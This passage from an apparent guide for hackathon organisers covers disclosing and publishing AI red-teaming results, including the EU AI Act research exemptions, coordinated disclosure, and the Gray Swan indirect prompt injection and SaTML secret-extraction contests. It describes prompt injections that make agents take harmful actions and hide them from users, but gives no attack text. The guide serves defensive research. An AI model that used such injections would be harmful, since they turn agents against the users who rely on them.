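- The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The last condition excludes a good deal. A £1 donation isn't significant harm, but emptying someone's savings would be.

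The EU AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if they are developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system before it goes on the market or into service. That work must still comply with other EU law, including data protection law, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

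Article 2(8) therefore clearly covers a team that tries a manipulative chatbot on simulated customers. It does not cover the invented team that posted its subscription chatbot in a student forum, because that team tested the chatbot on the public. A study with consenting volunteers in a fictional situation is much closer to laboratory work, although lawyers might disagree about an online study that recruits people at home.

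The forum team might rely on Article 2(6), which doesn't repeat the limit on real-world testing. But most hackathon teams build on commercial models that weren't developed solely for research, and according to the Act's preamble, other AI systems used in research remain subject to the Act's rules. Even without either exemption, the ban would apply only if the test caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The student in the example was already in debt, so the team could hardly be confident that the test was safe.

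The Act also applies to people outside the EU if they use an AI system whose output is used in the EU, so a team in Montréal that tested its chatbot on a German student forum could fall under the same ban as a team in Berlin.

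## Reporting flaws to those who can fix them

A hackathon team that finds a way past a chatbot's safeguards usually can't fix the flaw itself and has to rely on the company behind the chatbot. Until the company fixes it, anyone who learns of the attack can use it. Software security's standard procedure for this is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, usually with a deadline.

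Koch, Hartung and colleagues explain in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* that the procedure is a compromise between two simpler ones. If a researcher tells only the company, the flaw is kept from attackers, but the company can ignore the report. Publishing immediately forces the company to act, but attackers can exploit the flaw before it is fixed.

### How software security does it

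Coordinated disclosure usually takes five steps:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and writes down how to reproduce it.
2. The finder works out who is responsible and sends them a private report.
3. The company acknowledges the report and checks it.
4. The company repairs the flaw and releases the repair, called a patch.
5. The finder publishes the details, either some time after the patch or when a deadline passes without one.

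The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Trail of Bits, a security research company, gives a software maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker does so, Trail of Bits waits another 30 days before publishing to give users time to install it, so a patch on day 80 means publication on day 110. If the maker has no patch by day 90 and hasn't proposed another schedule, Trail of Bits publishes anyway. The maker can ask for 14 more days, but Trail of Bits then publishes on day 104 even if the patch came out on day 103.

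Other companies have different policies on deadlines for flaws they find in third-party software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* replaces a 90-day deadline with much shorter ones for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed deadline.

| | Trail of Bits | Anthropic, from 2027 | OpenAI |
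|---|---|---|---|
| Time to release a patch | 90 days | 30 days for the more serious flaws, 45 for others | No fixed limit |
| Extension | 14 days on request | 14 days if the maker is making progress | Case by case |
| Wait after the patch | 30 days | Usually 30 days before full technical details | Usually publishes only with the maker's consent |
| If nobody replies | Publishes on day 90 | Goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May inform coordinators or the public |

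Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers can also use AI to find the same flaws quickly, but people still have to fix them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of those reports were probably too recent for anyone to have acted on them, so the share may rise, but it still suggests that a finder can easily send more reports than the recipients can handle.

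### Where AI models differ

Coordinated disclosure works best when one company is responsible for a flaw, can fix it, and can get the fix to everyone affected. Flaws in AI models often don't meet these conditions.

Responsibility for a flaw is hard to assign because the same model appears in many products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude, which people use through Anthropic's website, its programming interface, or other companies' products. If a bank's chatbot reveals an account number, the fault may lie in the bank's instructions or in the underlying model. A team that can't tell which should report the flaw to both the bank and the model's developer.

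Flaws in a model are also harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. A model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so there is no single mistake to correct as there might be in a faulty line of code. The developer can block a particular attack string or train the model to resist similar ones, but a reworded attack may still succeed.

Many AI companies don't treat jailbreaks as reportable flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI companies. Eleven of their policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three accepted reports of them. OpenAI excluded some problems that "cannot be fixed directly". Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be infeasible. The argument about sessions is fair when the output is merely offensive, but not when the user relies on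 it to defraud someone else.

Reproducing an attack takes extra work because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. OpenAI accepts reports of attacks that hijack a user's AI agent only if the attacks work at least half the time. A team should therefore report how many attempts it made and how many succeeded, instead of sending one screenshot.

Whether a fix reaches users depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can update it for everyone at once. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can release a better version but can't change or recall the old copies, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep using those.

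### Vulnerabilities and flaws

Security researchers generally use "vulnerability" for a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw more broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can harm people even if nobody is attacking the system.

In a contest at the DEF CON security conference, the organisers gave participants a language model called OLMo and its model card, which describes what the model does well and where it falls short. The card included statistical claims, such as that the model would refuse at least 95% of a certain kind of toxic question. One bad answer couldn't disprove a claim like that, so participants had to show that the model failed more often than the card stated, or in ways the card didn't cover.

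The winner of the prize for best single submission describes learning this during the event, in an account published by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The winner first got the model to give dangerous advice it should have refused. This counted as a vulnerability and earned a small reward. The winner then noticed that the card didn't address legal advice, and asked the model about laws that didn't exist, which it confidently summarised. A first report with eight such prompts wasn't enough for the higher reward, so the winner resubmitted with 20.

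A lawyer could have made the same mistake by accident, so no attacker was needed. The organisers also chose an unusual remedy for a security contest, adding a warning to the model card that the model might give professional advice and couldn't replace a qualified professional. The warning was quick and easy to add, but it only helps people who read the card.

A hackathon team can use the distinction between vulnerabilities and flaws to decide what to send the developer. The developer needs the attack and the steps to reproduce it if the team is reporting a vulnerability, or enough examples to show a pattern if it is reporting a flaw. For a flaw, the team may also ask for a change to the documentation, the product or the advice to users.

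### Attacks that also work on other models

An attack on one company's model may work on its competitors' models too. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, after the Gray Swan competition that CAISI helped to analyse. Participants hid instructions in material such as emails, web pages and code, and tried to make an AI agent follow them without telling its user. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded.

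The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models in the competition and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 had been the hardest model to attack, and the 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten it worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25–64% of the time on other vulnerable models. CAISI likewise reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, but not the other way around.

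Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit something fundamental about how models follow instructions to beat strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for a weaker model. This is plausible, but participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. The strongest result is based on only 44 attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, so the figures for newer models may differ.

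Given this finding, a team that breaks a very robust model should assume that less robust ones are vulnerable too. If it tells only the company whose model it tested, it may inform the developer with the best defences and leave out those whose users are in more danger. A team that breaks a weak model has less reason to alert the makers of the most robust ones, but it should still consider alerting the makers of similarly weak models.

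Companies can't be relied on to pass the warning along. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. Even in the Gray Swan competition, each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, while AISI and CAISI received everything. So the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which were the most likely to work on other models, did not go directly to the other companies.

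### Whom a team should tell

Koch and colleagues sort the possible recipients of a security report into suppliers, developers, platforms and authorities. For a hackathon team, that translates into:

- the developer of every model on which the attack has worked
- the company that built the application, if the attack depends on its instructions or tools
- the platform that distributes the model, if people can download it
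- an outside coordinator, if the flaw affects several companies or one of them doesn't reply
- the authorities, if the flaw could cause severe harm or the company appears to be breaking the law.

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, handles flaws that affect many software makers, and Trail of Bits may turn to it in such cases. It can be particularly useful to a student team, because a company is more likely to recognise CERT/CC's name than the team's.

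The team can try the attack on a few other models, using a dummy secret each time, to find out which other developers to notify. It shouldn't test a dozen just to be thorough, since each test may break another company's terms of service and developers can test their own models once they have the report.

### When the weakness is in people

Suppose a team finds that a certain kind of message persuades lonely people to send money, whichever model writes it. Developers can train their models to refuse to write such messages, but a fraudster can use another model or write them by hand.

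Advance notice is still useful if somebody can act on it. A bank could delay unusual payments, a dating site could warn its users, and a charity for older people could tell its volunteers what to look for. But the deadline loses most of its purpose, because it exists to make a company finish a repair and no complete repair is coming. Once these organizations have had time to prepare, waiting longer does little to make publication safer, so the team has to decide what to publish on other grounds.

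Privacy research has a similar problem and no general disclosure requirement. Koch and colleagues reviewed 42 papers from leading conferences in which researchers had looked for security or privacy problems. Of the 23 security papers, 16 reported telling everyone responsible, compared with four of the 19 privacy papers. The sample is small and probably overrepresents studies of legal compliance, because Koch and colleagues chose privacy papers that mentioned European or Californian privacy law.

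They don't conclude that privacy researchers are simply careless. A security flaw is likely to be attacked, so researchers can reasonably assume that it will cause harm, but a breach of a privacy rule may harm nobody. Evidence is also harder to get, because a researcher can see an app sending personal data but not what the company does with it afterwards. Choosing whom to tell is political too, since telling the company may help it avoid a fine, while telling a regulator makes the researcher an informant.

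These objections also apply to manipulation. A companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving may be working as its maker intended. In that case, a private report would give the company 90 days to prepare its defence. If the behaviour looks accidental, the team should tell the company first. If it looks deliberate and harmful, a regulator may be the better recipient, especially in the EU, where the practice could fall under the ban on manipulative AI. The organiser and the team should decide together, because students shouldn't bear sole responsibility for accusing a company of breaking the law.

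### Where reports can go

Working out where to report a flaw can take longer than finding it. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of AI companies had no public channel for reporting security problems, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems and found that their forms had between seven and 53 fields and only three allowed anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing ways to report flaws.

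A company may also have several reporting channels. Anthropic's main bug bounty covers its code and infrastructure. It excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers, but the company accepts reports of those at a separate email address. It promises to acknowledge bounty reports within three business days.

Anthropic's rules could confuse a team whose attack works on several models. It asks researchers not to reveal a flaw to any third party without its written permission, but it also lets them report similar flaws to other organisations. The safest way to follow both rules is to send each company a separate report about its own product, without mentioning the others.

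FLARE-AI is a reporting system meant to replace separate forms with a single report. It has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and it suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, released it on 1 July as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. A team can use it to write a clear report, but should still check that each company has received a copy.

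If an image model produces sexual material involving children, that material must never go into an ordinary report, because possessing or sending it may be a crime even if it is synthetic. FLARE-AI includes a question about this at the start and directs people to the appropriate authorities. Hackathon organisers should give the same instruction at the opening briefing.

### Legal protection for testers

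To report a flaw, a researcher has to admit testing for it, and the test may have broken the company's terms. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out that terms against "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection can deter honest researchers. In an earlier review of seven leading developers, Stanford HAI found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research, and that AI companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws.

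The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found this promise in 67% of disclosure policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of those that didn't. On 20 January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne launched a standard version for AI research that other companies can adopt, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

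These promises have limits. Anthropic decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith, and its safe harbour covers only those who do no more than necessary to prove the flaw and keep none of the data they find. It is unclear whether the promise covers jailbreaks, which are outside the bounty. A company's promise not to sue also can't bind a prosecutor, or another company whose server the team's agent broke into.

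An organiser can reduce the risk by reading the relevant policies before the event and listing which models teams may attack and how. Written permission from one or two developers would be even better.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

A team might show that a freely available model can run a persuasive fraud from start to finish. This ability would come from the model's skill at conversation, not from an error in the product. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a reporting system for such abilities in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Finders, including independent researchers, would send evidence to a central coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the important reports to defenders, such as government agencies and AI companies, before the public learned about them.

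The proposal by O'Brien and colleagues suits manipulation better than ordinary coordinated disclosure does, because it doesn't require a patch. Defenders could instead measure the danger, protect likely victims or develop countermeasures. The proposal's definition of dangerous capabilities would include deception, persuasion and manipulation, alongside weapons development and cyberattacks.

The main difficulty is defining what should be reported. Many of the experts interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. Companies that are unsure what counts may report everything to avoid blame, which would overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little because they fear that legal protection won't apply. Persuasion is especially hard to classify because every competent chatbot can persuade to some degree. A usable rule would need a threshold, such as a measured effect on people compared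 with what a human fraudster achieves.

In the Gray Swan competition, two government institutes receive every attack, an arrangement that resembles a small part of this system. But it covers only attacks submitted to one arena, so a weekend team working elsewhere has to contact defenders itself.

### A timeline for a weekend team

In this invented example, three people at a hackathon find a piece of text that makes a chatbot reveal a dummy account number. It works in 14 of 20 attempts on a model from a company called Alder. It also works on models from Birch and Cedar, and on one from Dahl that anyone can download. The team sends its reports on Sunday, which is day 0.

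| Day | What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | The attack works on all four models | Stops refining it, records the exact text, model versions and success rates, and calls the organiser |
| 0 | The hackathon ends | Sends each developer a separate report, informs a coordinator and proposes publication on day 90; gives the judges a private copy |
| 3 | Alder, Birch and Dahl acknowledge the report | Answers their questions |
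| 15 | Cedar still hasn't replied | Asks the coordinator to contact Cedar |
| 40 | Alder blocks the attack | Confirms the repair but publishes nothing, because the other models are still exposed |
| 46 | The team has been invited to present at a workshop | Presents only what the companies have agreed to |
| 75 | Birch repairs its model and Dahl releases a new version | Moves publication to day 105, so people have 30 days to replace Dahl's old version |
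| 90 | Cedar has missed the original deadline | Sends Cedar the new date, directly and through the coordinator |
| 105 | The waiting period ends | Decides with the organiser what to publish |

The team uses one publication date for everyone because the same text works on all four models. If the team followed the Trail of Bits schedule separately for each company, it would publish Alder's flaw on day 70, five days before Birch and Dahl had repairs.

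Ninety days is a cautious choice. A 45-day deadline would release the results sooner and leave less time in which an attacker might find the same flaw, but in this example only Alder would have met that deadline. The team should shorten the schedule if it learns that somebody is already using the attack. Anthropic aims for seven days when attackers are actively exploiting a software flaw.

The disclosure schedule fits poorly with a hackathon's calendar. The follow-up workshop in Paris took place 46 days after the January 2026 event ended, and organisers usually want to publish projects much sooner. They can judge the full write-up in private and list the project under a neutral title until the waiting period ends.

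By then one team member may be sitting exams and another may have started a new job, so someone on the organiser's staff should track the dates, keep the correspondence and send the reminders. That person also needs a plan for Cedar, which may never reply, and for the old copies of Dahl's model, which will still be vulnerable on day 105.

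## Deciding what to publish and who decides

On day 105 of the invented timeline, the team has a write-up, a simulated bank chatbot, a record of its tests and one attack text that still works on old copies of Dahl's model. The team can decide separately how to share each one. It could, for instance, put the write-up online and send the attack text only to people who need it.

### Six forms of release

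From the most open to the least, the team has these options:

- Everything public: anyone can download the whole project, including the attack text.
- Method without working attacks: the write-up explains the weakness, the tests and the success rates but leaves out the attack text.
- Environment without attacks: the team publishes the simulated chatbot and the program that checks for a leaked account number, and other people supply their own attacks.
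- Gated release: anyone may ask for the attack text, but applicants must first identify themselves or accept conditions.
- Private sharing: the team picks the recipients, such as the four developers.
- Nothing: the team keeps the project to itself.

Each form gives something different to defenders, attackers and replicators (researchers who repeat a study to check whether its results hold).

| Form of release | What a defender can do | What a replicator can do | What an attacker can do |
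|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Test a system with the attacks and train it to resist them | Repeat the whole study | Copy the attacks |
| Method without working attacks | Look for the same weakness | Build similar attacks and compare success rates | Use the idea, after working out the rest |
| Environment without attacks | Test a system with new attacks | Check the setup and scoring, but not the reported results | Practise on a realistic target |
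| Gated release | Everything, once approved | Everything, once approved | Nothing, unless they pass the check or a copy leaks |
| Private sharing | Repair the flaw, if they are among the recipients | Usually nothing | Nothing, unless a copy leaks |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, until somebody else finds the flaw |

The order is only a rough guide to danger. An environment with automatic scoring may help an attacker more than a general description, and in a manipulation project the method can be the dangerous part.

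Gated release also requires someone to check applicants and answer their questions, possibly for years after the hackathon. A student team can't promise that, so the organiser or a university has to take over the job.

### The 1% that Gray Swan published

Gray Swan's competition on hidden instructions combined most of these forms. The three-week contest had a $40,000 prize pool. Dziemian and colleagues designed 41 scenarios in which an AI agent carried out an ordinary task, such as sorting email, reviewing code or operating a website. In most of them, a program checked whether the hidden instructions had made the agent take a particular harmful action, and a language model scored how well the agent's reply concealed the action.

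The 464 participants submitted 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each model-scenario pair to build a benchmark of 2,679 attacks. They published 95 attacks, about 1% of the successes.

An attack was included in the 95 only if it worked on Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, and failed in the researchers' tests on every closed model (one that runs only on its developer's servers).

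This is a reasonable way to limit the extra help that publication gives attackers. When the researchers reran the benchmark, 53% of the attacks worked on Qwen, more than on any other model they tested, so 95 more examples probably add little to what an attacker could already do. Any harm falls on people who use downloaded copies of Qwen.

The rule is less strict than it sounds, though, because the researchers tried each attack only once on each model. An attack that works one time in ten on a closed model has a 90% chance of failing a single test and therefore of qualifying for release. If the researchers had tried it 20 times, that chance would have fallen to about 12%. An organiser who copies the rule should repeat the tests, at least for the small set of attacks about to go online.

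Only AISI, CAISI and the partner companies received any of the other successful attacks. Everyone else can download the test environment and the scoring program. Gray Swan will also run the full benchmark on request, so a developer can learn a model's score without seeing the attacks.

Outsiders therefore cannot check several of the main results:

- The ranking of the models, from a success rate of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depends on attempts that only a few organisations can read.
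- The language model that scored concealment gave marks out of ten, with a pass mark that the researchers took from their experience of earlier contests and did not adjust for this one. Outsiders can't see how often it misjudged a reply.
- The transfer finding relies most heavily on the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5. None of them can be in the public set, because Opus is a closed model.

The 95 attacks are also a poor test of any closed model in the competition. They are public because those models resisted them, so a company that ran them would get a nearly perfect score and learn very little.

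Trust matters here because some of those involved had an interest in the outcome. Anthropic proposed the competition, and the three most robust models were its own. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan sells security testing and advertises its stock of unpublished attacks, so secrecy helps its business as well as safety.

None of this shows the ranking is wrong. Participants saw random names instead of the models' real ones, and most models faced a similar number of attackers. AISI and CAISI could recheck the results, but they also advised on the scoring and the paper. It would be better for a researcher with no stake in the competition to rescore a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If 5% of attacks were scored wrongly, a sample of 300 could estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

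The withheld attacks may also be less dangerous than readers would expect from their number. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, which a real attacker usually can't do. The organisers had also asked for the companies' additional filters to be turned off, so some of the attacks would fail on the products people use. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the contest regularly because attacks and defences go out of date quickly. That would be a good reason to release each old set of attacks once developers have replaced the models it targeted and someone has checked that the attacks no longer work on the new ones.

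### Contests that published more

The organisers of a 2024 contest at SaTML, an academic conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, published everything. Teams wrote defences to stop GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 from revealing a secret string, then tried to extract the secrets that other teams were protecting. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

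The contest attracted 163 registered teams. The organisers accepted 44 defences after checking that the models remained useful for ordinary questions, and attackers broke each one at least once. The organisers released all 137,063 attack chats, including 5,461 in which the attacker extracted a secret, along with the defences and the contest software.

From the start, participants were told in the rules and the chat interface that using the system meant accepting that the organisers might publish their chats. The organisers also looked for sensitive personal attributes in the data and reported finding none. They chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change or sell the data, so they can't forbid a particular use later.

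*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* includes a short risk assessment in its supplement. It acknowledges that somebody could use the chats to develop stronger attacks or to train a program that breaks defences automatically. It judges that this risk is very limited because the data is so narrowly focused, and that the benefits to researchers outweigh it.

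That was probably the right decision, because the secrets were invented and the defences protected nothing outside the contest. Gray Swan's participants, by contrast, were making agents take harmful actions, and those agents ran on models that companies were selling at the time. But the SaTML organisers' reasoning is weaker for methods that work on other systems, and they didn't estimate how many of the chats contained such a method.

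Full release also let other people check the work. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the label marking a chat as successful is occasionally misleading, for example when a team extracted a secret in one chat and entered its guess in another. They looked at a sample and concluded that such errors were rare. Anyone can test that conclusion by reading the same chats, but almost nobody can check Gray Swan's benchmark this way.

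HackAPrompt, a series of online contests in which people attack AI systems, covers subjects with very different levels of danger. The first contest, in 2023, drew more than 3,000 participants and over 600,000 prompts, according to Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 2.0* (2025). Learn Prompting planned five tracks for the second contest and described three: familiar attacks for beginners, attacks on agents, and more speculative threats. It put chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards in the beginners' track, alongside misinformation and hate speech.

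By the launch, those weapons-related hazards had their own track. Learn Prompting's *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI* lists a $50,000 prize pool for that track and $60,000 for another, due to open in June, on agents and other topics. OpenAI sponsored the contest.

HackAPrompt lists two public datasets on Hugging Face. One comes from the first edition, and the other has about 16,900 entries from a track named after Pliny, a pseudonymous specialist in jailbreaks. Neither comes from the weapons track. The organizers may have decided to keep the most dangerous submissions private, but the absence of a dataset doesn't prove that they did.

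If a contest puts weapons-related attacks in a separate track, the organiser can publish the other submissions without searching through hundreds of thousands of prompts for dangerous ones. Participants can also learn before they enter whether their work will become public.

### Hazard review at Apart's hackathons

At a weekend hackathon, the material usually isn't on one platform, so the organiser has to review what each team hands in. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues planned a hazard review for the biosecurity event in April 2026, in which reviewers would flag code or data that made misuse easier and the organisers would withhold it from the open release. The programme also included a session on information hazards and responsible disclosure.

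Restricting code and data instead of rejecting whole projects is a good choice because the team can still publish its findings, but it works less well when the findings themselves are hazardous. The plan, written before the event, names no reviewers and includes no appeal process or criteria, so a team would not know in advance what might get its code restricted.

The timing of the hazard review also matters. The organisers planned for more than 40 judges, and if the review takes place after judging, several of them may already have a dangerous file in their email and on their laptops. A quick check as submissions arrive would let the organisers remove the riskiest files before judging. Judges could then see those files only if they couldn't score the project without them.

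For the manipulation hackathon in January, the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance asked participants to submit "open-source benchmarks, detection tools", data analyses and other work. On its page, the community promises open publication but doesn't mention a hazard review, although Apart may have run one.

An invitation like this makes it harder to withhold anything. Anyone may use open-source software for any purpose, so a team can't release a persuasion-tuned model as open source and forbid fraudsters to use it. A team that entered because of the promise could also fairly complain if the organiser later refused to publish its work. The invitation could instead ask for open-source work "unless the hazard review restricts part of it".

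Apart's announcement of its 2024 hackathon on AI and democracy refers to a Responsible Disclosure Policy.

### Rules written for research organisations

Some AI safety organisations have more detailed rules for their own staff. Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, sets out its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Every new project starts with the tightest restrictions, and anyone who wants to relax them has to justify it. The organisation also removes sensitive details from what it publishes.

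An earlier policy from Apollo Research set three levels of access: secret (for named individuals), private (for all staff and perhaps some outsiders) and public. By default, the director chose the level after consulting whoever had proposed the project. Apollo would widen access in small steps where it could.

Conjecture, an AI company, used the same three levels in its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people on most intellectual tasks. It would not cover a dataset of manipulative messages, but an organiser could still use its procedure.

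Anyone at Conjecture could ask for a project to start as secret, and the company would normally agree. An appointed coordinator knew about every secret and private project. A private project could become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company agreed.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a "disclosure ladder" with four levels:

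- L0: everything is public, as far as the law allows.
- L1: the work is public, apart from sensitive prompts, weights or attack details.
- L2: approved outsiders can see the sensitive material under agreed terms.
- L3: the researchers announce that the material exists and why they are holding it back, and release it when the risk has fallen.

Each restriction would need approval from a committee including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the subject. The committee would write down who could misuse the material and how, and how likely and serious the harm would be. It would also note whether milder measures would work, which level of restriction it chose and when it would reconsider. The members would sign a public record of the decision. If someone objected, a committee with at least half its members new to the case would review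 it.

| | Apollo Research | Conjecture | Navaie | Apart's event in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Norms in use, published in November 2025 | Company policy from July 2022 | Proposal from July 2026 | Plan for one event |
| Starting point | Most restricted | Secret, if anybody asks | Public, unless a committee justifies a restriction | Private until the hazard review |
| Who decides | The director, under the earlier policy | Project members, the coordinator and trusted outsiders | A committee with outside members | The organisers' reviewers |
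| How material becomes public | Someone makes the case for it | All the members and most of the outsiders agree | A set date or condition arrives | It passes the review |

The biggest disagreement is over whether publication or restriction needs to be justified. At Apollo, someone has to show that openness is safe, whereas under Navaie's scheme an incomplete form is itself a reason to refuse a restriction. Apollo's approach suits an organisation whose staff study dangerous abilities every day. Most hackathon projects are closer to the sycophancy benchmark, and an organiser who demanded an argument for releasing each of 70 projects would delay a lot of harmless work. A sensible compromise is to keep everything private for a week or two and then publish whatever the reviewers haven't flagged.

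Navaie and Conjecture also disagree about whether to reveal that a restriction exists. Navaie wants a public record of restrictions so that nobody can use safety as an excuse to hide weak or embarrassing results. Conjecture told staff to reveal as little as possible about secret projects, because even its interest in a known technique might draw attention to that technique. An organiser can satisfy both concerns with a vague entry, such as "one project, attack text withheld, next review in June". Naming the model and the type of weakness would help an attacker more than it would help anyone checking the organiser's honesty.

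Navaie's ladder has no level for permanent secrecy. That works well for a flaw that a company can fix, but a weakness in human judgement may never become safer to describe, in which case the committee would keep postponing publication.

A hackathon would need to change the committee as well. The team should explain its project but not vote, since it is competing for a prize. The organiser wants impressive projects to show sponsors, so at least one voting member should come from outside. The workload would be manageable if the committee met only for flagged projects. An event with 85 projects would have about one major case, at the rate Apart once reported. Even if ten projects needed a closer look, three people spending an hour on each would take 30 hours in total.

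Nobody has yet shown that such a committee makes good decisions. Navaie tested a rubric for scoring research papers on eight published examples, but the rubric is a different part of the proposal. The same paper includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external red-teaming of its main claim. The sample is tiny and one person did all the coding, but the result suggests that replicators seldom use the access they have. Withholding an attack therefore prevents less checking in practice than it could in principle, though it also removes any chance that the checking will improve.

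### What an organiser can enforce

Conjecture asked employees to sign non-disclosure agreements and said it would dismiss anyone who intentionally leaked secrets. Hackathon participants are volunteers who usually own their code, and they can upload it from their own laptops at any time, whatever the reviewers decide.

Registration is the best time for an organiser to set conditions. A condition introduced after a team has done all the work will look unfair and may have no legal force. NIST, the US standards agency, requires entrants to its generative AI challenges to accept a participation agreement when they register, and to own the algorithms they submit or have the owner's permission to use them. Under Prompt Labs' *HackAPrompt 2023 Challenge Rules* (2023), taking part counted as agreeing to the terms.

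Even a valid agreement mostly works by making expectations clear. An organiser could sue a student who broke it, but suing would be expensive, and the attack would already be online.

Private repositories are more useful. The organiser can create one for each team in an account it controls and open it to the public after the review. This prevents the most common accident, in which a team works in a public repository from the start and publishes everything before anyone has reviewed it. It won't stop a team member who wants to leak the project, because each member can keep a copy.

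The organiser can also withhold prizes. GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile phone industry's association, requires submissions to follow its agreement and makes GSMA's decision on prizes final. But prizes influence only the teams that expect to win them. If five teams had shared the $2,000 at the manipulation hackathon, Apart would have had no prize money to withhold from the other 65 projects. More people care about a place on the project page, a certificate, written feedback or a recommendation for a fellowship.

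If a restricted project gets less credit than a public one, teams have a reason to hide their projects' dangers from reviewers. A team that reports a hazard and accepts a restriction should therefore receive the same prize and ranking as it would for a public project, along with a letter describing its work in terms an employer can understand.

Some organisers demand much more from entrants. In May 2026, the Zero Day Initiative, which runs a software hacking contest, required participants to register as researchers and demonstrate their attacks in person. An organiser who has met someone and knows their name has more influence over them than one who has only an email address. But a remote hackathon for newcomers would lose many participants if it had the same requirements.

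Confidentiality terms should be much narrower than those of OpenAI's biological bug bounty. A set of terms for a weekend event could be as short as this:

- The team owns its work and gives the organiser permission to review it and to publish the parts that pass.
- Until the review ends, the team keeps attack texts, harmful datasets and model weights in the organiser's private repository.
- The organiser gives a decision within 14 days. If it misses the deadline, the team may publish its write-up without the restricted files.
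- Any restriction applies to named files and has a date for reconsideration.
- The team may always report a flaw to a company that can fix it, to a coordinator or to the authorities.
- A team that breaks these terms loses its prize, its listing and its place in follow-up programmes.

The third term protects the team from an organiser who stops answering. The fifth prevents a sponsoring company from using confidentiality to hide a flaw in its own product.

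The most reliable control is to withhold material that mustn't leak. If the model's weights and the environment stay on the organiser's server, participants can't publish them. They can still publish the attacks they wrote, so what gets published often depends on each participant's choice.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several people have the same dangerous result and any of them can publish it, the least cautious person decides for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if everyone means well, the result still gets published if one person underestimates the danger.

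Suppose that publishing a certain attack would do more harm than good, and that each person who has it stands a 5% chance, independently of the others, of judging it safe. With n people, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each person independently judges correctly 95% of the time, the chance that at least one member of a four-person team is wrong is about 19%. If five such teams find the same attack, the chance that at least one of the 20 people is wrong rises to 64%.

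Dziemian and colleagues found in the Gray Swan data that a single participant had written a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Gray Swan can guard its dataset carefully, but once it has awarded the prizes, it also relies on that participant's judgement.

People who share a result can escape the curse by agreeing on how to decide before anybody acts. The rule they choose affects both kinds of mistake. For three people who are each wrong 5% of the time, the chances are:

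| Rule | A hazardous result becomes public | A harmless result stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can publish | 14.3% | 0.01% |
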